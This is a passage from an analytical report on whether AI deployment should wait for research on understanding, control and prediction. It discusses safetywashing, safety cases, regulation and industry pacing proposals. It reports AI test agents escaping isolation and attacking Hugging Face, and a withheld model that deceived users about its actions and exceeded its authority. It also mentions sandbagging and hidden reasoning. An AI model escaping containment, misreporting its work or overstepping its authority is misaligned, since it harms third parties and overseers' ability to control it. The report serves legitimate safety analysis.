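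The Singapore agenda contains both kinds, and it shows that a lack of basic research is not always the problem. The 2026 edition concludes that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. It describes the science for addressing AI-generated images of child abuse as comparatively mature, and says the real challenges are standardisation, adoption and building safeguards that users cannot easily remove.

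For other problems, nobody has an adequate method. According to the edition, it is unclear how reliably future models will recognise well-designed tests, and no established method can estimate a model's worst behaviour with high confidence. In these cases, a developer who fixes each fault as it appears may never find the rare ones. The 2025 edition recommends more work with "model organisms", models with planted faults like those in the auditing games, and cites a survey that found this area underrepresented. This work doesn't directly improve any product, but it helps developers judge how far to trust an audit that finds no faults.

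### Safetywashing

Some critics suspect that some of what is called safety research is really capability work. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) use the title term to mean presenting progress in general ability as progress in safety. They tested whether models' scores on safety benchmarks simply follow their general ability.

They first combined the results of 12 ability tests, covering subjects such as mathematics and medicine, into one capability score per model. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test results along which the models differ most. For 26 chat models, this single score accounted for about 71% of the variation in all 12 tests. The researchers then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed. When there are no ties, the formula is

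correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) / (n × (n² − 1))

where n is the number of models. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 in capability and 2, 1, 3, 5 and 4 in safety. The differences are 1, 1, 0, 1 and 1, the sum of their squares is 4, and the correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8, or 80%. If the safety ranks were 4, 1, 3, 5 and 2, the sum would be 20 and the correlation zero.

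Scores on two popular tests of "alignment" with human preferences correlated closely with capability. The correlation was 78.7% for MT-Bench, in which a language model grades conversations, and 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, in which users vote for the better of two answers. The correlations with the computing power used in training were almost the same. A company could therefore raise its "alignment" score just by training a larger model.

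Ren and colleagues compare these figures with the average correlation between ability tests, which is 67.5%. This comparison makes the result look slightly stronger than it is, because a combined score correlates better with each test it includes than those tests do with one another. A combined score that accounts for 71% of the variation typically correlates at about 84% with a single ability test. By that standard, MT-Bench is almost an ordinary ability test, but Chatbot Arena also measures something else.

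Correlation also cannot show why the two rise together. Richer companies may both train larger models and spend more on safety, so the safety work could be real. Some safety does come from ability, since more capable systems are less likely to cause random accidents, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. But the same systems could do more harm in the wrong hands, so a single "safety" score can mislead.

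Defenders of alignment research reply that a model's abilities may carry over to new situations while its goals do not, so researchers still need to work on goals even if the scores are correlated. Ren and colleagues answer that if such cases persist as models improve, current alignment benchmarks fail to capture them. That is a good reason to distrust the benchmarks, but not to stop the research, which may be aimed at the failures they miss.

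A fairer test would compare models of equal capability. Suppose models usually gain 5 points on a safety benchmark for every 10 points of capability. If a new model gains 10 points of capability and 7 of safety, only 2 of the safety points are evidence of progress beyond what the added capability would usually bring. Some research on the agendas would easily pass this test because it makes models less capable. Unlearning, for instance, tries to suppress a model's knowledge of dangerous biology, but it also impairs some legitimate uses.

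A separate charge is that safety research speeds up capability work, and this is true of some of it. Scaling laws are research on predictability, but developers also use them to decide which large model to train next. An explanation of how a network reasons might help someone build a network that reasons better. But companies are also more willing to adopt safety methods that make their products more useful. The 2026 Singapore edition lists doubts about agents' reliability and security among the main obstacles to their adoption.

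Scalable oversight is the hardest case. The UK Alignment Project devotes many of its questions to it, but the 2026 Singapore edition cautions that it is not uniquely valuable for safety, because developers could use it to build systems that people can no longer reliably monitor. Both positions are reasonable. Better oversight reduces risk if developers would otherwise have built the same systems with worse supervision, but it may increase risk if poor oversight had been keeping them from building those systems.

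## Should deployment wait for this research?

The six agendas set out what researchers should study, but mostly leave open whether developers should hold back their AI systems in the meantime. The case for holding them back has four premises:

1. Widely used advanced AI can cause severe harm that is hard to reverse.
2. Testing alone cannot set an upper limit on that harm.
3. Better understanding, control and prediction would supply the missing assurance.
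4. This knowledge will not arrive in time as a by-product of making AI more capable or of using it.

The conclusion is that developers should not deploy advanced AI widely until the research has reached a stated level.

The case needs all four premises. Someone who accepts the first three but thinks researchers learn fastest from systems in use could conclude that developers should release systems sooner. The case also needs the words "a stated level". Without them, a developer could claim that any amount of research met the condition, and an opponent could claim that no amount did.

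### Reversible and irreversible releases

A company that runs a model on its own computers can offer it to a few customers, watch what happens and withdraw it if something goes wrong. Developers call this staged release, or iterative deployment when they use each release to learn how to make the next one safer. In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, defended the approach as "a tight feedback loop of rapid learning and careful iteration". It has worked for some failures, as in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o flatter its users excessively and OpenAI withdrew it within days.

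Rare failures are harder to catch this way. Suppose a model does serious damage once in a million requests, and a company first releases it to 1,000 people who each send 10 requests a day. In a month they send 300,000 requests, and the chance that none of these does serious damage is

(1 − 0.000001)^300,000 ≈ 74%

The company will therefore probably see nothing wrong. If it then releases the model to 10 million people who send 100 million requests a day, the model will do serious damage about 100 times on the first day. If the damage is bad tax return advice, the company can withdraw the model the next morning and compensate the customers, but if it is attacks on hospital computers, the withdrawal will come too late to protect the patients.

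A company that publishes a model's weights cannot withdraw the model. For models that a company keeps on its own computers, the first premise is true only of failures that do great damage before anyone can react. These failures are a small share of AI failures, but they include the cases that worry people most.

### Uses that tests can cover

Some systems are narrow enough to test properly. A post office that wants a program to read handwritten postcodes can test it on a million real envelopes. Next year's envelopes will look much the same, the program can only output a postcode, and the worst it can do is delay a letter. The post office therefore doesn't need to understand the program's internal computation before using it.

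This objection is correct, and it limits the conclusion to systems that can do many different things or whose mistakes are very costly. But the system itself has to be narrow, not just its advertised use. If the post office puts a general-purpose model on its help desk, customers can ask it about anything. If the model can also change delivery records, a customer may trick it into redirecting someone else's parcels. Removing its access to the records would make the system narrower and less useful, but much easier to test.

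### Medicines, fences and missing explanations

People often rely on things that nobody fully understands. US regulators approved lithium for mania in 1970 because trials showed it worked, and researchers still disagree about how. Critics of the third premise can reasonably ask why deploying an AI system should require more than a good trial.

Test results for an AI model may be a weaker guide to its behaviour after deployment than trial results are for a drug such as lithium. Lithium from a pharmacy is chemically the same as lithium in a trial, and it acts on a patient in the same way whether or not a researcher is watching. A model with evaluation awareness may behave differently in tests. Developers also replace their models every few months, so evidence about one version may not apply to the next. The harm from a medicine falls mostly on the people who take it, whereas an AI agent can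 harm people who have never used it.

The comparison still weakens the demand for a full explanation of how a model works. A regulator needs evidence that test results will hold in real use, and understanding the model's mechanism is only one way to get it. If researchers could show that a model behaves the same way in tests as in real use, ordinary statistics would provide much of the assurance that people now hope to get from interpretability.

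Another objection is that safeguards outside the model may be enough. A company can restrict what a model has access to, monitor its actions and require a person to approve the dangerous ones, just as a zoo can fence in a tiger without understanding its brain. But the zoo has to know how high a tiger can jump, and the company similarly has to estimate what its model can do, which takes research on predictability. Building and testing the safeguards is also research on controllability. The objection is therefore a good argument for spending less on interpretability and more on control, but not for doing without research.

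A more serious weakness of the third premise is that the research might fail. No method yet gives high confidence that a frontier model has no dangerous hidden objective, and nobody knows whether one ever will. If deployment had to wait for such a method and none ever came, the delay would become a permanent ban. Supporters of the condition should say whether they would accept that.

### Learning from use

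Engineers built steam engines long before physicists could explain them. Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water out of mines in 1712, and Sadi Carnot published the work that founded thermodynamics in 1824. Carnot was trying to understand engines already in use, which he could not have done if engineers had been required to wait for a theory.

Developers have also learned about AI from its use. ChatGPT's first users exposed flaws that OpenAI's tests had missed, and the company forecasts common misbehaviour by replaying real conversations. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that the 2023 proposals to pause AI "made little sense" because researchers could not have used the extra time well. He says that year's models could not act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree, and he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting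 on bacteria. He calls today's models, in contrast, "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

Amodei is right that researchers need capable models to study, but his point is about building models, and a developer can study a model for a year without selling access to it. Wide use adds revenue and knowledge of how people use the system. Both are valuable, but the knowledge comes mostly from failures that are frequent, visible and survivable. Steam boilers exploded throughout the nineteenth century, and an explosion on the Mississippi steamboat *Sultana* in 1865 killed more than 1,100 people. Engineers could learn from these disasters because each one was obvious and affected one place. If a model quietly inserted security flaws into thousands of companies' software, people would learn very little from the failure until somebody noticed it.

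Making models more capable can also reduce what people know about them. GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's, and OpenAI acknowledged in its November 2026 statement *People must remain in control of the future* that models have become harder to monitor as they became more capable. This is good evidence for the fourth premise, though it concerns only one method of oversight.

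### The cost of delay

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion does not follow unless we also consider the harm of waiting. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and he writes that his father died of a disease that doctors could cure a few years later. If he is even partly right, a year's delay would lead to many deaths that a released system might have prevented.

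A delay is worthwhile if

reduction in the chance of catastrophe × loss from catastrophe > yearly benefit × years of delay

Suppose a system would bring benefits worth 1 unit a year and a catastrophe would do 200 units of harm. Delaying deployment by a year gives up 1 unit of benefit, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than half a percentage point. The postcode reader's worst failure might do harm equal to a tenth of a year's benefits, so a year's delay would not be worthwhile even if it removed the risk completely.

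Nobody knows the real figures, and people who disagree about them will draw opposite conclusions from the same formula. But the formula does show that the same waiting period for every AI system would be a mistake, and that a delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of catastrophe. A two-year wait in which nobody does the research would delay the benefits by two years without reducing the risk, so a rule that makes developers wait also has to ensure that somebody pays for the research.

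### Competition between companies and states

If one company waits and its rivals do not, most of its customers will use a rival's model. Society then keeps most of the benefits but is only slightly safer, and the company that waited may lose its business. OpenAI writes that it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 "at a real competitive cost", and that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards.

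States face a similar problem. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He supports slowing down, but he also wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips so that it cannot use the time to overtake the United States (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*). Beijing is therefore likely to reject a slowdown on the terms that would make it acceptable to Washington. China dismissed the American calls for a slowdown as a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*. President Trump also rejected the idea. Alberto quotes him in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* as saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

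Competition is a strong objection to waiting alone, but not to a condition that binds everyone. Each company or state might prefer that all of them wait, but still prefer to go ahead if the others do. A common condition depends on outsiders being able to check that everyone is keeping to it, and a secret training run is much harder to detect than a public release.

### The German scientists' reversal of the 90% rule

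The Federation of German Scientists published one of the earliest arguments for putting the burden of proof on developers. Its research team, Bartosch and colleagues, objected that the 90% rule of the 2017 Asilomar conference treats unlimited development as normal and each restriction as an exception that needs near-unanimous support. They thought that developing or using the technology should need 90% approval instead, based on the precautionary principle, which calls for protective measures against a possible grave danger before anyone can calculate its probability.

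With 100 participants, 11 opponents could keep a restriction out of the Asilomar text, whereas under the reversed rule the same number could stop a technology. The two rules give the same result when nearly everyone agrees, but when opinion is divided, developers can go ahead under the first rule and must wait under the second.

Bartosch and colleagues also noted that principle 21, on catastrophic risks, asks only for "efforts" in planning and mitigation, which can be proportionate to the risk and still fail. They wanted states to agree on red lines in advance and enforce them, with bans or moratoria where necessary. Products would be allowed onto the market only after an adequate safety assessment. They also proposed public funding for research on risks alongside technical development, and suggested pilot projects in a clearly defined space, where little could go irreversibly wrong and independent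 auditors could check the results.

They thought that some errors of advanced AI would always be inexplicable, so they called for stricter rules on control and liability to compensate, rather than demanding complete transparency first. This is more realistic than making deployment wait for an explanation of every failure. But their main example of a safety assessment is extensive testing in realistic scenarios, which is not enough if the second premise is right.

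Bartosch and colleagues did not specify whose approval would count under the reversed rule. Votes among AI researchers, citizens and governments could give three different results, and a small group could block a useful medical system for reasons unrelated to safety. The rule also treats doing nothing as safe, though it is unsafe for a patient who needs a medicine the system might have found.

Bartosch and colleagues expected that someone would ignore a ban on advanced AI to gain power, and noted that when one country gives up a technology, others sometimes take advantage. They argued that this does not excuse gross neglect of precaution, because countries have given up dangerous technologies before, including biological weapons and the coolants that damage the ozone layer. But they conceded that countries have usually done so only after the harm occurred, so these examples are weak support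 for a ban that would have to come before any harm.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, from October 2025, is the strongest version of the condition that has wide support. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and a broad scientific consensus on safety and control. It has more than 71,000 signatures. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, the signatories include five Nobel laureates, the two most cited scientists of all time, religious leaders, and political figures from the left and the right.

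The condition is stricter than the four-premise case because it applies to development as well as deployment, and because even a proof of safety would not be enough if the public remained opposed. It is also narrower, because it exempts today's chatbots and specialised systems. This exemption partly answers the objection that delay would deprive people of AI's benefits. The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* argues that AI tools could help solve the most pressing problems without superintelligence. Patients would lose a great deal from the ban if only a far more general system could find new medicines, but less if a specialised system could find them.

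The Statement names only one of the three properties, controllability. But a consensus that something "will be done safely" is a forecast, so scientists could hardly reach it without better methods of prediction. Regulators would also need these methods to enforce the prohibition. Developers can forecast a model's loss before they train it, but they are much worse at forecasting its capabilities, so a company could build a superintelligent system while sincerely expecting a weaker one. To prevent this, a regulator would have to stop some training runs that would have been harmless.

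The Statement's brevity helped it win support from people who agree on little else, but it leaves important terms undefined. Nobody has specified what share of which scientists would make a broad consensus. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports the organisers' polling, in which 64% agreed with the Statement's position and 5% supported the status quo. An organiser's own poll is not the best evidence, and people can support a ban in a survey without considering what they might give up. Still, the gap is so large that better wording probably wouldn't produce a majority for the status quo.

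### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of an unreleased model. About 1,200 AI agents were supposed to work in isolation, without internet access. Instead, they exchanged some 70,000 notes and messages and got online. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models, according to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*. Engadget's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach* explains that the agents were looking for solutions to their test. Nobody had told them to attack the company. OpenAI's staff had noticed and blocked unauthorised internet access in May but did not understand how much the agents were doing.

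The harm occurred before deployment. OpenAI did not intend to release the model, so a rule against releasing it would not have prevented the harm. A rule on internal deployment might not have applied either, since the company was evaluating the agents and not using them for its own work. When the debate about a slowdown began in September, Elon Musk, who runs a rival AI company, said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. That measure would not have prevented this harm, because OpenAI was already withholding the model.

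For highly capable agents, the condition would be better applied when a model could first affect anything outside its developer's control, whether in training, in a test or in a product. However, developers cannot be expected to produce the results before the first test, because they need tests to find out what a model can do. The biologists of 1975 had the same problem and dealt with it by matching containment to estimated risk. A developer could assume that a new model is somewhat more capable than forecast, contain it accordingly, and relax the restrictions only as evidence accumulates. Amodei's proposals of November 2026 move in this direction. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), he wants companies to assess a model's risks before training it, before using it internally and before releasing it.

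The incident is weaker evidence about released products. Engadget notes that the agents were in a test setup with limited protections, and considers the breach a failure of safeguards rather than a sign that AI is about to take over. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) includes difficult tasks "without a safe exit" among the causes, which suggests that part of the remedy is better test design. Supporters of outside safeguards can fairly reply that the incident shows what happens when such safeguards are incomplete. But OpenAI had believed that these agents were isolated. It knew what limits it had set but was wrong about whether they would hold, and better research on control and prediction should make such mistakes rarer.

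The investigation also shows how little outsiders can learn when the developer sets the terms. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent researchers to OpenAI's offices. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that OpenAI let them in for only a few days and limited their work to the week of the attack, although the agents' misconduct had gone on for two months. METR used AI models to help analyse the records, and its chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, found the models' analysis "very credulous" about the agents' own reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo said that a corner shop needs paperwork to sell a hot sandwich, while for OpenAI's swarm of agents there is "no oversight, no requirements, no licensing".

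### Proposals to pace the frontier

In 2026, the proposals for a slowdown came largely from people who build these systems. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They fear that AI systems will soon automate AI research and that capabilities will then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control them. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for slowing this process deliberately. They want governments and companies to have the option of slowing down, which they think the world currently lacks, but they do not ask anyone to use it yet.

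Some signatories added reservations. Ilya Sutskever, who runs the company Safe Superintelligence, wrote that the effort has to be international and that "a bad implementation can make things worse". John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, without waiting for the government.

In September, Amodei went further and called for companies to slow the improvement of their models. He gave two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it increasingly helps to build its own successors, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, no better aligned, could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is one man's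 estimate, and experts have a poor record with such forecasts. His plan has three steps:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators permanent access similar to that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
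- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei wants pacing to give companies enough time to make their models safe and outsiders enough time to confirm it. He stresses that this does not mean halting training or technical progress, and thinks an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the risk.

Pacing gives research more time, whereas the four-premise case makes deployment depend on the results. Suppose researchers need three years to develop a reliable test for hidden objectives, and a slowdown gives them two. With only the slowdown, the dangerous models would arrive a year before the test. If deployment depended on results, developers would have to hold the models back until the test was ready, even if that took thirty years. Pacing therefore carries less risk of an endless delay but more risk that dangerous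 models arrive before the research is finished.

OpenAI's statement of November 2026 is closer to a condition tied to results. It proposes that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they go beyond each of a series of capability thresholds, with monitorability as the main criterion at the first one. To set the thresholds, OpenAI would use perplexity alongside other evaluations. Perplexity is another way of expressing a language model's loss:

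perplexity = e^loss

A loss of 1.90 gives a perplexity of about 6.7, meaning the model is on average as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 6.7 equally likely ones. Lower values are better. Developers can forecast perplexity well, so they could tell in advance when a training run would cross a threshold. But, like the loss, perplexity does not show which dangerous abilities a model has, and it depends on the test text and on how the model divides words into tokens. A company could also make a finished agent more dangerous by giving it better tools, without changing its perplexity. Deployment decisions would therefore have to rely heavily on the other evaluations.

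Altman also wants limits on how far AI can exceed human intelligence, even if it is perfectly aligned. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes him admitting that this is "not a natural position for me". "I love technological acceleration," he wrote, "but I love people more."

### Critics of the slowdown

Some critics agree with much of Amodei's diagnosis but do not trust him to act on it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial competition makes the risks worse, since "the arc of any emerging technology bends toward money". He therefore questions whether the industry should regulate itself, especially when the company proposing it is winning the race and preparing to go public. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, looks to the companies' finances to explain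 the proposal, and suggests that spending billions on a race for the most capable models may not be the best sales pitch.

The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* predicts that regulation would protect today's leading AI companies. "Onerous regulations will strangle new companies in the cradle", it argues, because only rich companies can afford to comply. The article also casts doubt on evaluators' independence, noting that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years for evaluation work.

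An interested party can be right about a risk, so doubts about Amodei's motives do not refute his argument. They are, however, a good reason to have someone else write and enforce the rules. The strength of the cartel objection depends on which companies the rules cover. A law that applied only to the most capable models would exempt most new companies, but not one trying to catch up with Anthropic. An agreement among leading companies to slow down would limit competition between them, as cartels do, and Amodei himself expects it to face legal difficulties.

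Verification is a more practical problem. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* calls this "a pause you cannot see". Nobody outside the company saw the original date, the company decides when its safety work is good enough, and its new products kept appearing in the meantime. A public release is easy to observe, which is an advantage of setting conditions on deployment rather than on training, although the Hugging Face incident shows that such conditions come too late for some risks.

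Embedded evaluators could check such claims, but Mowshowitz doubts that companies have given them the full access they promised. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he criticises the plan as too weak, the opposite of The American Conservative's criticism. He thinks an unwilling company could easily game the required risk reports and audits, and he wants Amodei to say whether a pause would be desirable if every relevant country and company took part.

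If everyone paused, no authoritarian state could get ahead, so Amodei could not use competition as a reason to continue. He would have to rely on his other two reasons, which are the benefits of AI and his belief that companies can build it safely. He has promised to stop if he ever loses that belief. Mowshowitz finds no explanation of why Amodei holds it, or of how he would find out that he was wrong.

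## What current rules require before deployment

Outsiders cannot check Amodei's belief that companies can build AI safely. In aviation and nuclear power, companies write down the reasons for such a belief in a safety case, which others can check for mistakes. Most current AI rules require less. They require developers to test, document and supervise their systems, but usually let them decide whether the results justify a release.

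### Safety cases

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as concerning deployment in a given context, so its claim has to state what is safe, where and to what degree. The evidence consists of test results, proofs, inspections and records. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, usually by breaking the claim into smaller ones that people can check separately. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) takes "safe enough" to mean that a system does not pose unacceptable risk, so somebody has to decide what risk is acceptable before the argument can succeed or fail.

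Suppose a hospital wants an AI agent to read patients' messages and book appointments. The main danger is that it offers a patient with chest pain an appointment in three weeks. The developer claims that such a mistake will get past the hospital less than once a year, and supports this with four smaller claims:

| Smaller claim | Evidence | What could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can only book, move and cancel appointments | Inspection of its permissions, and attempts by security testers to get around them | The testers may have missed a way around |
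| It misses fewer than 0.1% of urgent messages | 3,000 urgent test messages, none missed | Real messages may be vaguer than the test messages |
| A nurse who rereads the messages each afternoon catches 90% of the misses | A trial with planted mistakes | A vague message may mislead both the agent and the nurse |
| The agent behaves in use as it did in the tests | A month of supervised use | The model may have recognised the tests, and a month may be too short to show a rare failure |

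If 20 urgent messages arrive each day, a miss rate of 0.1% means the agent misses one every 50 days. The nurse catches nine in ten of these, so one gets through every 500 days and the claim holds. But if the nurse tends to overlook the same messages as the agent and catches only half, one gets through every 100 days and the claim fails. Writing the argument down lets a critic find this weakness without knowing anything about neural networks.

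The fourth claim is the hardest to support with today's science, because models may behave differently when they recognise a test. The hospital can tolerate some doubt about this claim, since its agent's narrow permissions limit the damage. The developer of a frontier agent that writes software and uses the internet would have to rely much more on the agent's own behaviour, and no method reliably shows that such a model has no dangerous hidden objective. Tests of whole systems are also harder to interpret than tests of models alone. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, explains in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that each step from a model to a system to several interacting agents adds sources of variation to the results.

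### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has provisions close to all three properties, but they apply only to systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used to decide on credit, jobs or school places. Article 13 requires a system to be transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output, and to come with instructions that describe its accuracy, limits and foreseeable risks. Article 14 covers control, requiring that people can oversee the system effectively, override its output and interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life, and the developer must declare the accuracy figures. Article 15 does not mention predictability, and although users can estimate average performance from the declared accuracy, they cannot use it to work out which answers will be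 wrong.

The developer of a bank's loan network could meet both Article 13 and the ISO/IEC definition of transparency without knowing why the network had refused a loan. Article 14 would require that a loan officer be able to overrule the network. An officer who reviews 200 refusals a day might almost never use that power, so the article also requires measures to keep supervisors aware of the tendency to trust the network too much.

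For most high-risk uses, including credit, the developer does the assessment itself before selling the system, and public authorities can inspect it later. An independent body must take part in some cases, such as for many medical devices.

The high-risk duties are not yet in force. They were due to start applying in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date applies to uses such as credit and recruitment, and the later one to AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

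Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has imposed separate duties on developers of general-purpose models. They must document how they built a model and give the companies that build on it the information they need. If a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the developer must also test it, including with adversarial attacks, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act does not specify how well anyone must understand the model.

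A code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, goes further by setting a condition for release. Signatories may proceed with a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable, and they must give their reasons to the European Commission's AI Office. This resembles a safety case, but each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, so two companies could reach opposite decisions about identical models.

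### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, mainly requires disclosure. A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model escapes the control of its developer or user. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and state how much outside evaluators were involved. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation, such as misleading the public about these risks or breaking the company's own framework. A company could disclose a serious risk, release the model anyway and still comply, if its framework allowed the release.

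New York came closer to setting a condition for deployment. The version of its RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 banned the release of a frontier model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments agreed with the governor removed the ban and brought the act close to California's law. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

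In both states, the law applies mainly to models deployed outside the company that developed them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company uses to meet its legal duties in California and Europe, covers models it has deployed externally. It covers internal use only in some cases, where a model might get around oversight. OpenAI's main safety policy is a separate document, which the company describes as going beyond what the law requires.

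### Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety policies

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, used to contain an unusually clear promise to pause development if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped it. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The familiar reason is that one company stopping alone does little to make the world safer. But the change also shows how little a voluntary condition binds a company, since Anthropic could remove the promise once it became hard to keep.

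The new version relies on published plans and on regular Risk Reports, in which Anthropic argues that the remaining risk from its models is low enough. In May 2026, METR (2026) published an external review of the February Risk Report's section on whether models up to Claude Opus 4.6 could cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the report relied substantially on evidence that the public cannot see, such as internal tests and a survey of how Anthropic's staff use the models. METR saw some of this evidence through other work with the company, but did not judge whether Anthropic was right to leave it out of the report. The review appears to have been more than a formality, because METR expected Anthropic to revise the report. However, it came out three months after the report, so it could not have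 informed a decision made in February.

OpenAI's safeguard requirements depend on what a model can do. Under *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A "High" model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and a "Critical" model could open new ones. High models need safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before deployment, and Critical models need them during development as well. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends the safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees their decision.

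These conditions depend on predictability, because a developer who underestimates a model's abilities will apply the wrong level. They require little transparency. The 2025 version listed the behaviour most relevant to control, including "sandbagging" (deliberately doing badly in a test) and undermining safeguards, under separate research categories without the binding thresholds. In August 2026, after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI admitted that its rules were out of date and began to rewrite them, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

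### OpenAI's safety cases for training

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed a condition that would apply much earlier than deployment. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation, ideally a full safety case, before a developer continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its actions. OpenAI calls a full safety case an "aspirational north star" and does not expect the documents to be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges with each increase in capability.

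The guidelines are fairly concrete about what the evidence should cover:

- Developers should check the training tasks and scoring for flaws that reward cheating, and set limits on how often a model recognises tests before a run has to stop.
- The programs that score a model should not see its chain of thought, so that training does not teach it to hide its reasoning.
- Developers should let models attack the sandbox, the closed environment that is supposed to contain them, and keep records that no agent can alter.
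- If nobody responds to an urgent alert in time, the run should pause automatically.

OpenAI's proposed guidelines for training frontier AI safely do not cover internal or external deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Several senior managers, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, would review each safety case, and each would have a veto, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The managers responsible for a training run would also answer for its safety in their performance reviews.

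All of these reviewers work for OpenAI. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz would like the board and ordinary technical staff to have a veto too. He thinks the guidelines would be a great improvement if the company followed them in full, but not enough to make a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also wants an attempt at misconduct to count as an incident even when a safeguard stops it. That would provide far more evidence, since failed attempts are probably much more common than successful ones.

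By November, OpenAI had extended the approach. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and another before public release. The company now trains frontier models without live internet access and monitors every internal deployment in which a model uses tools. The advisory group and the board committee "may" examine the decisions, which leaves open how often they do.

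### The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had already withheld one finished model because of doubts about control. In September 2026 it cancelled the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told The Wall Street Journal, in an interview that Mowshowitz quotes, that the model was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra and did not always tell users truthfully what it had done. It also did worse on what OpenAI calls "scope authorization". It continued with tasks without asking for permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even where that might be unsafe. An agent with this fault, asked why a website is slow, might restart the server without telling anyone.

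The decision shows that a company can test whether a model stays within its authority and act on the result. But no outside rule defined an unacceptable result, and OpenAI ran and judged the tests itself. In its stated reasons, OpenAI compared the model with its predecessor, not with a fixed limit. By that standard, a new model would pass if it exceeded its authority slightly less often than its predecessor, even if the predecessor did so very often.

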